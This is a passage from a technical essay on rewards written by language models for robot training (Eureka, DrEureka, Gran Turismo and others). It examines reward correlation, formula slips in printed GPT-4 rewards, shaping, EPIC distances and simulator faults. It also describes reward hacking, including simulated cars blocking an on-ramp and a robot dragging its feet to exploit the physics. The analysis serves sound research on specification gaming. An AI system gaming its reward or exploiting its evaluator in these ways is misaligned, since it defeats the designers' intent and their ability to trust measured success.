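They took a training run on a Eureka reward and collected every transition, which is a single step from one state to the next. They then calculated what each reward function would give for each transition, and computed the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

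ρ(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y).

Here X is the generated reward, Y is the expert reward, cov is their covariance and σ is a standard deviation. The result is 1 if the values lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one and 0 if they have no linear relation. Doubling one of the rewards or adding a constant to it does not change the result. Below, "reward correlation" means this number.

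Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the expert reward, and most of those outperformed it on F. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative. Ma and colleagues suggest that expert rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for rewards that are both different and better. They write in the appendix that the downward trend validates this hypothesis.

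The trend is weak support because two people would probably also agree less on a reward for ShadowHand, which has 211 observed variables, than on one for the cart-and-pole task, which has 4. Comparing several experts' rewards for the same task would show how much of the trend comes from such disagreement, but the benchmarks supply only one per task.

A single correlation for a whole training run can also hide agreement within each stage of training. Suppose that early in training the generated reward gives two transitions 0 and 1, and the expert reward gives them 2 and 3. Late in training, the generated reward gives two other transitions 10 and 11, and the expert reward gives them 0 and 1. At each stage the rewards agree about which transition is better, but the correlation across all four is −0.85 because the expert reward fell between the stages while the generated reward rose. A designer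 would have to calculate the correlation separately for each stage to see the agreement.

### ShadowHand: two slips in the formula

Ma and colleagues print the code of two negatively correlated rewards. They don't analyse it, so the following comes from working through the formulas.

One negatively correlated reward is for ShadowHand, the object-turning task. It has a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45, so the policy trained on it clearly beat the expert one on F. The simulator stores each orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers, and the quaternions q and −q describe the same orientation. GPT-4's code takes the dot product d of the object's quaternion and the target's. If θ is the angle between the two orientations, then |d| = cos(θ/2). The object is therefore on target when d is either 1 or −1, and as far off as possible when d is 0.

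The rotation term is e^(−0.5 · min(d, 1 − d)). According to a comment in the code, taking the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but the minimum is negative whenever d is negative.

| Dot product d | Angle from target | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |

The reward for an object facing exactly the wrong way can be as high as for one on target. The reward for an object on target is either 1 or 1.65, depending on a sign that has no physical meaning. Replacing the minimum with 1 − |d| would fix both problems.

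The formula is more usable than it looks, though. Above d = 0.5, the term rises as d approaches 1, and below 0.5 it rises as d falls to −1; both values represent the target. A policy that keeps turning the object in whichever direction raises the term will therefore reach the target, as long as the stored numbers change smoothly, though sometimes it has to turn the object the long way round, past 180°. This may partly explain why the policy did well, but GPT-4's comment suggests that the formula wasn't designed to work this way.

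The fingertip term has a similar error. For each of the five fingers, the code computes e^(−10x) if the distance x from the fingertip to the object's centre is below 0.1, presumably in metres. Otherwise, it multiplies the distance by zero, which gives e^0 = 1, the maximum. So a fingertip scores 0.61 at 5 cm and 0.37 at just under 10 cm, but 1 at any greater distance. The code averages the five values, multiplies the average by the rotation term, and subtracts a separate penalty of 0.5 if any finger is out of range.

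That penalty only sometimes offsets the slip. With a rotation term of 1 and every fingertip at 5 cm, the total is 0.61. If one finger moves out of range, the total drops to 0.19, but if the other four also move out of range, it rises to 0.50. With a rotation term of 1.65, the hand earns 1.00 with all its fingers close and 1.15 with all of them out of range.

The code alone doesn't explain why the correlation is −0.26, but two causes are plausible. First, the expert reward probably resembles the orientation term in Ma and colleagues' adapted Language to Rewards system, which is 1/(θ + ε), with ε a small constant. That term is the same for q and −q, and always rises as the object gets closer to the target, whereas GPT-4's term falls when d is between 0 and 0.5. Second, dropping the object would put every finger out of range, which GPT-4's reward sometimes favours and an expert reward probably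 wouldn't. Both look to me like mistakes that didn't prevent the policy from working, rather than design principles that run counter to human intuition.

### FrankaCabinet: one term drowns out the rest

The other printed reward is for FrankaCabinet, the cabinet-opening task. It has a correlation of −0.30 and a normalised score of 11.98. The code computes

r = 1/(1 + 20g) + e^(−20(f₁ + f₂)) + e^(20x),

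where g is the distance from the gripper to the handle, f₁ and f₂ are the distances from its two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open.

The first two terms can't exceed 1, but the third has no such limit. It is 1 when the drawer is shut, 7 at 0.1 m, 55 at 0.2 m, 403 at 0.3 m and about 2,400 at 0.39 m, where the drawer counts as open under F. At that point, one more millimetre adds 49 to the reward, nearly 25 times the most that the two grip terms can add together. The prompt's tip about exponentials keeps a term in range only if the exponent can't grow.

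A Pearson correlation depends on how far each value is from the average, so a few values in the thousands also dominate it. The −0.30 therefore mostly reflects the transitions in which the drawer was wide open, and it suggests that the expert reward was relatively low in them.

A negative correlation could be a sign of gaming. For this task, the adapted Language to Rewards system has a term for the distance between hand and handle, so the expert reward probably depends on the grip. If the policy flung the drawer open and let go, or hooked it open from the side, the generated reward would be very high and the expert reward might be low, but F would still record a success. That would satisfy someone who only wanted the drawer open, but not someone who wanted the robot to use the handle properly.

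But the expert reward may have barely worked, in which case a negative correlation with it isn't much of a warning sign. F is either 0 or 1 for this task, so a success rate can't be more than 1 above that of Sparse, the baseline trained directly on F. A normalised score of 11.98 therefore implies that the expert reward's success rate was within 1/11.98 of Sparse's, or about 8 percentage points.

Watching the policy open the drawer, or logging the gripper's position, would show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a large reward for opening the drawer is not counterintuitive, because the task is to open it.

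### A negative correlation with the same best policy

Even if both rewards were free of mistakes, a negative correlation wouldn't show that they favour different behaviour. This follows from a result about reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

Their method assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the ends, leaving γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term vanishes if the attempt goes on forever or ends in a state with zero potential. The second depends only on the starting state, so it changes the total for every plan from that state by the same amount and doesn't affect which plan is best.

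A small example shows how this can affect the correlation. A robot can be in state A or state B, and the attempt ends when it reaches G. It can stay where it is, move between A and B, or go from B to G. The true reward is 1 for going from B to G and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One shaped version uses a potential of 2 at B and 0 elsewhere. The last column instead adds a plain bonus of 0.2 for every step that ends at B.

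| Transition | True reward | With potential-based shaping | With a bonus at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B, stay | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | −0.29 | 0.97 |
| Best plan from A | B, then G | B, then G | B, then stay forever |

With potential-based shaping, the reward correlates negatively with the true reward, and the robot loses 1 point when it finishes the task. Finishing is still the best plan, because going from A to B to G is worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as under the true reward, while staying at A forever or going to B and staying there is worth 0.

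The bonus at B would keep a well-trained policy from finishing the task, even though its correlation of 0.97 makes it look far more faithful. Staying at B forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while going to G is worth only 1, so the policy would stay and collect the bonus. Popov and colleagues' arm did much the same when it held on to the brick instead of stacking it.

Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that are not potential-based. They also prove that any such addition can change the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. Such changes may still be harmless in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by working out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

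The example shows only that the sign of the correlation doesn't determine whether two rewards make the same behavior optimal. It doesn't show that Eureka's two printed rewards are equivalent to the expert ones. The cabinet reward gives e^(20x) at every step for having the drawer open, which is closer to the bonus at B than to a potential.

### A positive correlation that breaks under training

The bonus at B is a simple example of a more general problem. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour, and that optimising it then leads the policy away from such behaviour.

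They use this to define proxy rewards and reward hacking, their name for specification gaming. Both definitions rely on a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

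In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The true goal is to minimise everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well when the self-driving cars behave like human drivers. When training maximised average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, while drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely.

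Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern with a policy that set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and one that gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage some decisions cause, and the insulin proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The table shows the true reward in each case, where higher is better.

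| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy but kept near the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In every row, optimising a positively correlated proxy led to a much worse true reward than not optimising, and in traffic it was about 25 times as bad.

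The fourth column comes from a remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from their definition. If r is the correlation under the base policy, they prove that

(gain in true reward) ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with each gain measured from the base policy, in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how differently the new policy spends its time. It grows quickly if the new policy often visits situations that the base policy rarely visits. If the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees an improvement in true reward only while χ² is below 1.3 for r = 0.5, or below 5.3 for r = 0.9. If the new policy goes somewhere the base policy never goes, the guarantee doesn't apply at all.

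So a high correlation is useful only near the behaviour on which it was measured. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when a policy strays from the base policy. Policies trained this way beat the base policy in all three tasks, although only slightly in the pandemic task. The results are flattering because the paper reports the best of several penalty strengths as judged by the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

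Eureka instead measures the correlation over transitions from the whole of training, and it has no base policy because it trains every policy from scratch. A correlation that started positive and turned negative would match the breakdown that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, with the expert reward treated as the true one. A correlation that was negative from the start would suggest that GPT-4 had written a very different reward. The published values of −0.26 and −0.30 are compatible with both explanations.

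### Removing the shaping before comparing

A better comparison would ignore harmless shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that does this without training a policy.

Their reason for comparing rewards directly also applies to Eureka's use of F. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy will pass every test as long as it can reach A. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the policy will head for C, the outcome the user likes least. F can't reveal this fault because it only scores what the policy did in the training simulator.

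EPIC works as follows:

1. It converts each reward R into a standard form, C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over them. Any potential-based shaping changes the averages by exactly enough to cancel itself out.
2. It computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution.
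3. It converts the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

In the example with states A, B and G, the reward with harmless potential-based shaping has an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward, even though their raw correlation is −0.29. The reward with the harmful bonus at B has a distance of about 0.14, if the three states are equally likely in step 1 and the five transitions are equally likely in step 2.

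However, an EPIC distance of 0.14 looks small for a reward that stops the robot from ever finishing. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K · ‖R‖₂ · D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. With γ = 0.9 and D = 0.14, the bound is about 22 before multiplying by K and ‖R‖₂, which raise it further in this example. The most any policy can lose here is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this distance and becomes useful only when the distance is tiny.

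The bound also fails for exploits that nobody sampled. If the coverage distribution contains no cars parked on the on-ramp, no finite K satisfies the condition. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage for this reason, but broader coverage makes K larger and the bound looser.

Later papers found further limits to EPIC. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound". Roughly, this means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. This matters less for rewards written as code, which aren't fitted to data, though a formula can still give nonsensical values for impossible movements.

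Even so, EPIC would clearly improve on the raw correlation for Eureka's rewards, because it would show whether shaping explains the negative values. Eureka reports only the raw correlations.

### Generated rewards for a racing game

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful comparison. The team is different from Eureka's, despite the shared surname. Their system uses GPT-4o to write rewards for a simulated racing car, and another model chooses among the trained policies by comparing how they drive. The expert reward is the one used to train GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players of Gran Turismo.

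They evaluated every reward on the same recorded laps, rather than on the transitions from each reward's own training. Differences between the correlations therefore come from the rewards, not from different driving. The laps came from policies saved at regular points in a training run, so they include both clumsy and skilful driving. The car started each race in the middle of the field, so it was near other cars even when it drove badly.

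GPT-4o wrote each reward as a weighted sum of terms, so the researchers could also separate differences in weights from differences in terms. They measured each reward's correlation with Sophy's reward, first with GPT-4o's own weights and then with weights adjusted to make the correlation as high as possible. The adjustment raised the average correlation, but they still describe the tuned rewards as relatively novel compared with Sophy's.

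All 200 generated rewards included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% had a term for smooth driving. Sophy's reward covers all of these too, so the novelty doesn't come from entirely different concerns. GPT-4o did have some prompting, since the request asked for good sportsmanship and obedience to the rules. But the formulas for the same concern can differ a lot. For example, one of Sophy's collision penalties depends on an estimate of which car was at fault and grows with the square of the difference in velocity.

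The generated rewards were much more like each other than like Sophy's. When the researchers tuned the weights to match the best generated reward instead, the average correlation was nearly 1.0. GPT-4o was apparently writing much the same reward each time with different weights, which is evidence against the idea that sampling many rewards explores many different designs.

A reward's similarity to the expert reward, Sophy's, also predicted performance poorly. The correlation between similarity and finishing place was −0.177. First place counts as 0, so cars trained with more similar rewards did slightly better, but similarity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in finishing place. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues say this illustrates that human-designed rewards are not necessarily optimal. The evidence for that is weak, because the cars had completed only a fifth of the usual training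 and Sophy's own reward had already produced a champion.

In their most useful test for the question of gaming, the researchers took two generated rewards that had performed poorly and tuned their weights to match the best generated reward. On the recorded laps, both became almost perfectly correlated with it. The researchers then trained new policies on the tuned rewards. One reward improved. With the other, the car finished in better positions but collided with other cars more often, and its driving differed from what the best reward had produced, despite the near-perfect correlation on recorded laps.

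## Can a language model foresee what a simulator gets wrong?

Two rewards can give recorded driving the same scores and still train different policies, because each policy ends up in situations the recordings don't contain. Some of those situations can occur only in the simulator, because of its faults. A language model would have to know about these faults to write penalties that account for them, and Eureka's prompt contains very little information about them.

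### What the observation code reveals

The observation code that GPT-4 sees for Humanoid mentions the length of a time step (`dt`), the joint limits, and a `contact_force_scale`, but gives no values for them. GPT-4 can therefore tell that time advances in steps and that the joints have limits, but not how long a step is, what the simulator does when two bodies overlap, or how much torque the motors can deliver.

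The code also leaves out the rules that end an attempt, and these rules can matter as much as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of exploits, describes researchers who removed the rule that resets a walking robot when its torso drops too low. Their search for varied gaits then found an exploit like that of an earlier six-legged robot, which had flipped upside down to move quickly without its feet touching the ground.

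The text that language models learn from contains plenty of general physical knowledge, such as that friction affects grip or that overworked motors overheat. Knowledge of a particular simulator's faults is much rarer. Those faults depend on the version, the settings and the robot, and people often find them only by watching a policy exploit them. For example, nobody could have worked out from physics alone that Cheney's simulator took larger time steps for smaller creatures.

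A sensible penalty can also fail because the language model doesn't know the simulator's time step. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk smoothly in MuJoCo, whose standard step of 0.015 seconds consists of five substeps. When they forced a coarser step of 1/60 of a second and changed nothing else, the measured joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. They think the substeps had been averaging out the spikes from each foot hitting the ground. A smoothness penalty weighted correctly for one setting would be far too strong or too weak for the other. GPT-4 has to choose the weight without knowing the setting, although it can try to correct the weight later using Eureka's training statistics.

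Newer models can take in far more text than GPT-4 could in 2023, so they could read the rest of the environment's code. The time-step rule for soft robots was in the code, and a careful reader might have spotted it. None of the systems discussed here tests this. It also wouldn't work for every simulator, because some are now neural networks trained to imitate the world, and their blind spots aren't written in any line of code. *AI Finds A Way* warns that these blind spots effectively become laws of physics that an agent can exploit.

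### Why the search favours rewards without safety terms

Eureka searches for rewards as if the robot will work in the simulator. Ma and colleagues used it to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, and left every physics parameter unchanged, "ensuring physical realism". They therefore didn't make the task easier by changing the physics, but the default physics could still be wrong.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, dropped this assumption and tested policies on real robots. The goal is to maximise F_{M*}(A(M, 𝒯, R)), which extends Eureka's goal by scoring the policy in the real world, M*, and training it on a range of physics settings, 𝒯. The designer never has access to M* during training.

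A policy can often raise its simulation score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. A torque penalty would discourage this and lower the score, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring reward will tend to drop the penalty.

This is an argument about incentives, since Ma and colleagues don't report how often the search dropped a safety term. On some tasks the incentive is to keep such a term. They also trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, and print two successive rewards with their training statistics. In the second, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth actions from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average task score rose from 116 to 408. Dividing the smoothness penalty by its weight and by the length of the attempt shows that the average change in action per step fell from about 3.0 to 1.8 by the last reading. GPT-4 changed the height reward at the same time, so smoother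 movement may not explain the whole gain. But jerky movements presumably make it harder to stay on a ball, so here the precaution also helps the score. It is more likely to lower the score when the score measures speed.

### What the safety instruction changed

DrEureka tries to prevent such failures by asking for safety in the prompt. For the running task, GPT-4 has to write a reward that makes a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run at 2 metres per second. The prompt says that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with minimal changes in action. It also asks for a level torso at a height near 0.34 metres, smooth leg movement and joints that stay within their limits.

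GPT-4's final reward is

r = e^(−|v − 2|) · e^(−5|h − 0.34|) · e^(−5g) · L · e^(−0.1‖Δa‖),

where v is the forward speed, h is the torso height, g measures tilt, and Δa is the change in action since the previous step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

Without the instruction, the final reward was

r = e^(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25‖Δa‖ − 0.25‖ω‖,

where ω is the body's rotation speed.

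In simulation, the policy trained without the instruction ran at 1.83 m/s and the policy trained with it ran at 1.70 m/s. On the real robot, the first fell on its face at the starting line and scored 0, while the second ran at 1.21 m/s. Both had trained with fixed physics, so only the reward differed. F for this task is e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25) at each step, which gives 0.89 for a steady 1.83 m/s and 0.70 for a steady 1.70 m/s. A search that compared these two rewards by F would have kept the one whose policy fell on the real robot.

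The faster policy had learned to drag three feet and a hip along the ground. Ma and colleagues describe this as exploiting the simulation, but they don't identify which part of the physics made dragging effective. It could have been the friction, or simulated motors stronger than the real ones. Other published cases of a simulator exploit under a generated reward are hard to find. This may be because most studies of generated rewards test the policy only in simulation and judge it by F, which would hide such exploits.

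The dragging gait weakens the case for prevention, because it appeared even though GPT-4 had added penalties for abrupt actions and fast rotation without being asked. Such penalties are standard practice and are meant to prevent unphysical tricks.

Terms for height and tilt make dragging much less rewarding, and adding them didn't require knowing why dragging worked in this simulator. Under the reward written with the instruction, a robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 10 centimetres too low and tilted by 20 degrees earns at most 11% of the maximum reward. Standing still in the correct posture would earn about 14%.

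It's harder to say whether this foresight came from GPT-4 or from the people who wrote its instruction, because the instruction names nearly every term that GPT-4 then wrote. GPT-4 could clearly write such terms, and had rewarded torso height unprompted in Eureka's Humanoid task. The experiment is therefore consistent with GPT-4 having relevant knowledge but not using it until asked. A fairer test would mention only that the policy will run on a real robot, and leave GPT-4 to infer what that requires.

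The instruction didn't produce every precaution, either. Ma and colleagues give torque as their example of a safety term, but none of the three final DrEureka rewards they print penalizes torque, although the expert rewards for running and for turning a cube both do.

### When precautions are too heavy

An engineer could instead add safety terms to a finished reward by hand. Ma and colleagues advise against this because the new terms may interact badly with the old ones. If a safety term outweighs the rest, the policy can become too cautious to do the task. The researchers hoped GPT-4 would balance the terms better if it wrote them all together.

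That doesn't always happen. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints a Humanoid reward by Claude, Anthropic's language model, as an example of a failure:

r = 3.5·tanh(v)·u·d + 1.0u + 0.8d + 0.5h − 0.8|v_z| − 0.6p_hop − 8p_low − 8·(fell).

Here v is forward speed, v_z is vertical speed, and u, d and h reward an upright torso, the right heading and the right height. The terms p_hop and p_low penalize hopping and a low torso, and the last term applies when the attempt ends early.

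This reward has far more precautions than the ones GPT-4 wrote for Eureka. But if the posture terms peak at 1, a humanoid that stands still and faces its target earns 2.3 at every step. A fall subtracts 8 and ends the attempt, and a robot learning to walk will fall often. *LLMs as MDP Designers* suggests that the reward for moving may be too weak for the robot to discover walking, because it depends on posture and is combined with large penalties. A successful reward for the same task has a separate term for forward speed.

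DrEureka's running reward also makes speed depend on posture, and it worked on a real robot, so that dependence can't be the whole problem. DrEureka's reward gives only 14% of the maximum for standing still, while Claude's gives about 40%. DrEureka's robot also has four legs, which makes balancing easier than it is for the humanoid. Retraining the humanoid with smaller posture bonuses would show whether the bonuses caused the problem.

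### Testing the policy before varying the physics

DrEureka also uses domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's physics from one attempt to the next. A trick that works only at one exact level of friction stops being useful if the friction keeps changing. It is hard to choose how much to vary each setting, because too little variation leaves the policy fragile and too much can make the task impossible to learn.

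The method works as follows:

1. An initial policy trains on the generated reward with the default physics.
2. A program changes one setting at a time, over a wide range, and runs this policy in the altered simulator. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these limits, chooses which settings to vary, and picks a range for each. It does this 16 times, independently.
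4. A new policy trains on each of the 16 configurations, and the researchers try all of them on the robot.

The table gives some of the ranges for the running task.

| Setting | Range searched | Range where the policy succeeded | One of GPT-4's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |
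| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

Testing narrowed some ranges by a factor of a hundred or more. GPT-4's judgement also helped, by excluding a friction setting of zero. The policy apparently succeeded even at zero, perhaps because the setting applies to only one of the two touching surfaces. GPT-4 explained that its range covered surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt.

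Ma and colleagues then kept the generated reward fixed and varied only the choice of physics settings. They measured speed and distance on a 5-metre track in the lab.

| Physics settings in training | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Full tested ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within the tested ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
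| GPT-4, given no ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, given only the wide search ranges | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, given the tested ranges (average of 16) | 1.66 | 4.64 |

When GPT-4 wasn't given tested ranges, 15 of the 16 policies in each of the two experiments were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the robot's power cut-off. Ma and colleagues counted these 15 as zero, so the one remaining policy in the group given no ranges must have run at about 1.4 m/s and finished the track, which is as good as the result with human-designed ranges. GPT-4 could therefore guess a workable configuration, but nobody could have identified it without risking the robot on the bad ones.

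GPT-4's general knowledge still helped once tests had set the range for each setting. Within those ranges, the robot averaged 1.66 m/s with GPT-4's choices and 0.98 m/s with random ones. A conventional optimiser that adjusted the settings after each round of trials on the real robot reached 1.46 m/s.

These tests run entirely in simulation, so they measure how much change the policy can tolerate, not how the simulator differs from reality. They also vary only the 13 settings that people listed, so a fault in how the simulator calculates contacts could be present in every variation. Only the final trials on the robot could reveal it.

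### Do generated rewards beat human ones on real robots?

Across several surfaces, including artificial grass and a pavement, DrEureka's best running policy was 34% faster than a policy trained with the human-designed reward and physics ranges, and went 20% farther. In the lab, it ran at 1.83 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for the human-designed policy. The researchers identified the best policy by trying all 16 of DrEureka's policies on the robot, so the average of the 16 is a fairer figure. That average was 1.66 m/s, still 26% faster than the human-designed policy.

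Little of this advantage comes from the reward. With the human-designed physics ranges, the robot reached 1.35 m/s when trained on the generated reward and 1.32 m/s when trained on the human one, a difference well within the noise. Most of the advantage appeared only when GPT-4 also chose the physics ranges. The human-designed policy was also trained to run at a range of speeds, while DrEureka's was trained only for the test speed of 2 m/s.

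On the second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as it could. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, and the human-designed policy turned it 3.24. That is nearly three times as much rotation, or 190% more, not the nearly 300% more given in the paper's introduction. The average DrEureka policy turned the cube 4.67 radians but sometimes dropped it, which the human-designed policy never did.

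### Faults that people already knew about

Ma and colleagues also note that inaccuracies in the cube task's simulation produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed, so they asked for a modest speed of around 0.25 radians per second. Their prompt to GPT-4 doesn't mention this fault. It gives safety as the reason for the modest speed and adds that faster rotation is fine.

The expert reward and F both stop increasing at 0.25, which means that a false reading of 100 earns no more than a true reading of 0.25. GPT-4's reward keeps rising. Above the target it pays

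0.25 + (1 − e^(0.25 − ω)),

where ω is now the cube's rotation speed. This gives 0.47 at ω = 0.5 and approaches 1.25 at very high speeds. A false extreme reading could therefore earn five times as much as the target speed. GPT-4's code also defines an `angular_velocity_penalty_coefficient` that it never uses.

GPT-4 had removed a safeguard against a fault that it had no information about. There's no sign that any policy exploited this, and the best one worked well on the real hand. The formula may even have helped, because it rewarded turning faster than 0.25 radians per second and the expert reward didn't. At that speed, the cube turns only 5 radians in 20 seconds.

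For the yoga ball, people described the simulator's fault in the prompt for choosing physics ranges and asked GPT-4 to account for it. Isaac Gym treats the ball as a rigid solid, but the real one is hollow and squashy. GPT-4 chose a sensible workaround. It varied the bounciness of the robot and the ball, commenting that this could stand in for the missing deformation. The robot stayed on the real ball for an average of 15 seconds in the lab, with a person holding a strap to keep it from falling, and for over four minutes outdoors.

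Engineers who know a simulator well write penalties for its weaknesses. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) describes a hand-written reward with two penalties "to discourage exploiting simulator physics". The reward heavily penalizes foot speed during ground contact, which would discourage a humanoid from sliding along the floor. None of the generated rewards printed for Eureka or DrEureka has a term whose stated purpose is to stop the policy from exploiting the simulator.

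### Showing the model what happened

A language model that doesn't foresee a simulator's fault can still help find it afterwards. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics, in which a search guided by a language model designed solar structures that got extremely high scores in the first runs. Some designs had tiers floating in mid-air, and others exploited the simulator's coarse tracing of light. A human expert and an AI coding agent examined the winning designs, identified these faults, and patched the scoring function or the simulator before searching again.

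For robots, video is the obvious thing to show the model. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes HARMON, which gives a vision-language model rendered frames of a humanoid so that the model can refine the motion. *Large Reward Models* (2026) applies similar feedback to real robots and includes examples where the feedback corrected particular failures.

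Video can also mislead. Fu and colleagues asked four vision-language models to rate the gait of a walking humanoid in video clips. All four gave higher scores to jerkier movement, with an average correlation of 0.66 between the score and joint acceleration. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models interpret large limb movements as confident walking. DrEureka's safety instruction was meant to prevent jerky, energetic movement, so a model that judged gaits this way could make the problem worse.

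Joint acceleration rose by 136% when a policy was trained with the video score but without the system's smoothness correction. This is weaker evidence than the correlation. The system updates the score only once every 200,000 steps and adds the same amount to every step in between, so the score can't reward any particular movement and can only change how much the policy gains by staying upright. Removing the video score from the full system made no measurable difference.

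Training statistics can also fail to reveal a flawed reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026), a humanoid's reward lost its penalty on waist rotation because the settings came from a robot that turns with its hips. The humanoid's waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. Yet this policy did better than the corrected one on every logged statistic, with a reward of 27.4 compared with 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of attempts compared with 5.3%.

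A person wrote that reward, but a summary like Eureka's would have had the same problem. It reports only the reward's existing terms and overall figures such as the task score and the length of the attempts. With no waist term, the revision would probably have looked successful to GPT-4. A log of every joint's angle would have exposed the fault, and so would a video. Bora argues for the simpler approach of including every powered joint in the reward, with either a penalty or a target to follow. A language model could easily apply that rule without knowing anything about the simulator.

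## Does a stronger optimiser break a sensible-looking reward?

A reward can include every term it needs and still protect the robot less as training goes on. A term's influence depends on how much reward the policy can earn from the other terms, and a better policy can earn more. Eureka's published training log for the Humanoid running task contains a clear example.

### A height term that fades as the robot speeds up

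In the second round of that run, GPT-4 wrote the reward

r = e^v + e^h,

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and h is the height of the torso in metres. This looks sensible, since it rewards the robot for running fast and staying upright. Ma and colleagues print the average value of each term at ten points during training. The speed term rose from 1.05 to 204.21, while the height term stayed between 3.25 and 3.31.

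With the height term at 3.27, lowering the torso by 10 centimetres reduces the reward by 3.27 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 0.31 per step. A robot standing still has to speed up by about 0.27 m/s to offset that loss, but at the last reading an extra 0.0015 m/s is enough.

| Reading | Speed term | Approximate speed (m/s) | Extra speed that repays 10 cm of height (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
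| 2nd | 6.33 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| 3rd | 30.09 | 3.4 | 0.01 |
| 5th | 101.08 | 4.6 | 0.003 |
| 10th | 204.21 | 5.3 | 0.0015 |

The speeds are approximate, and the typical speed was probably lower, because the log gives averages of e^v, which a few very fast moments can raise a lot. The fitness function F, which measures progress and is presumably also in metres per second, was 3.67 at the last reading. At that speed, 10 centimetres of height is worth about 0.008 m/s, still over 30 times less than at a standstill.

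The same line of code gives posture meaningful weight early in training and almost none later. If training had stopped at walking pace, the two terms would have looked fairly well balanced. The exponential causes the problem, because under r = v + h, 10 centimetres of height would be worth 0.1 m/s at any speed.

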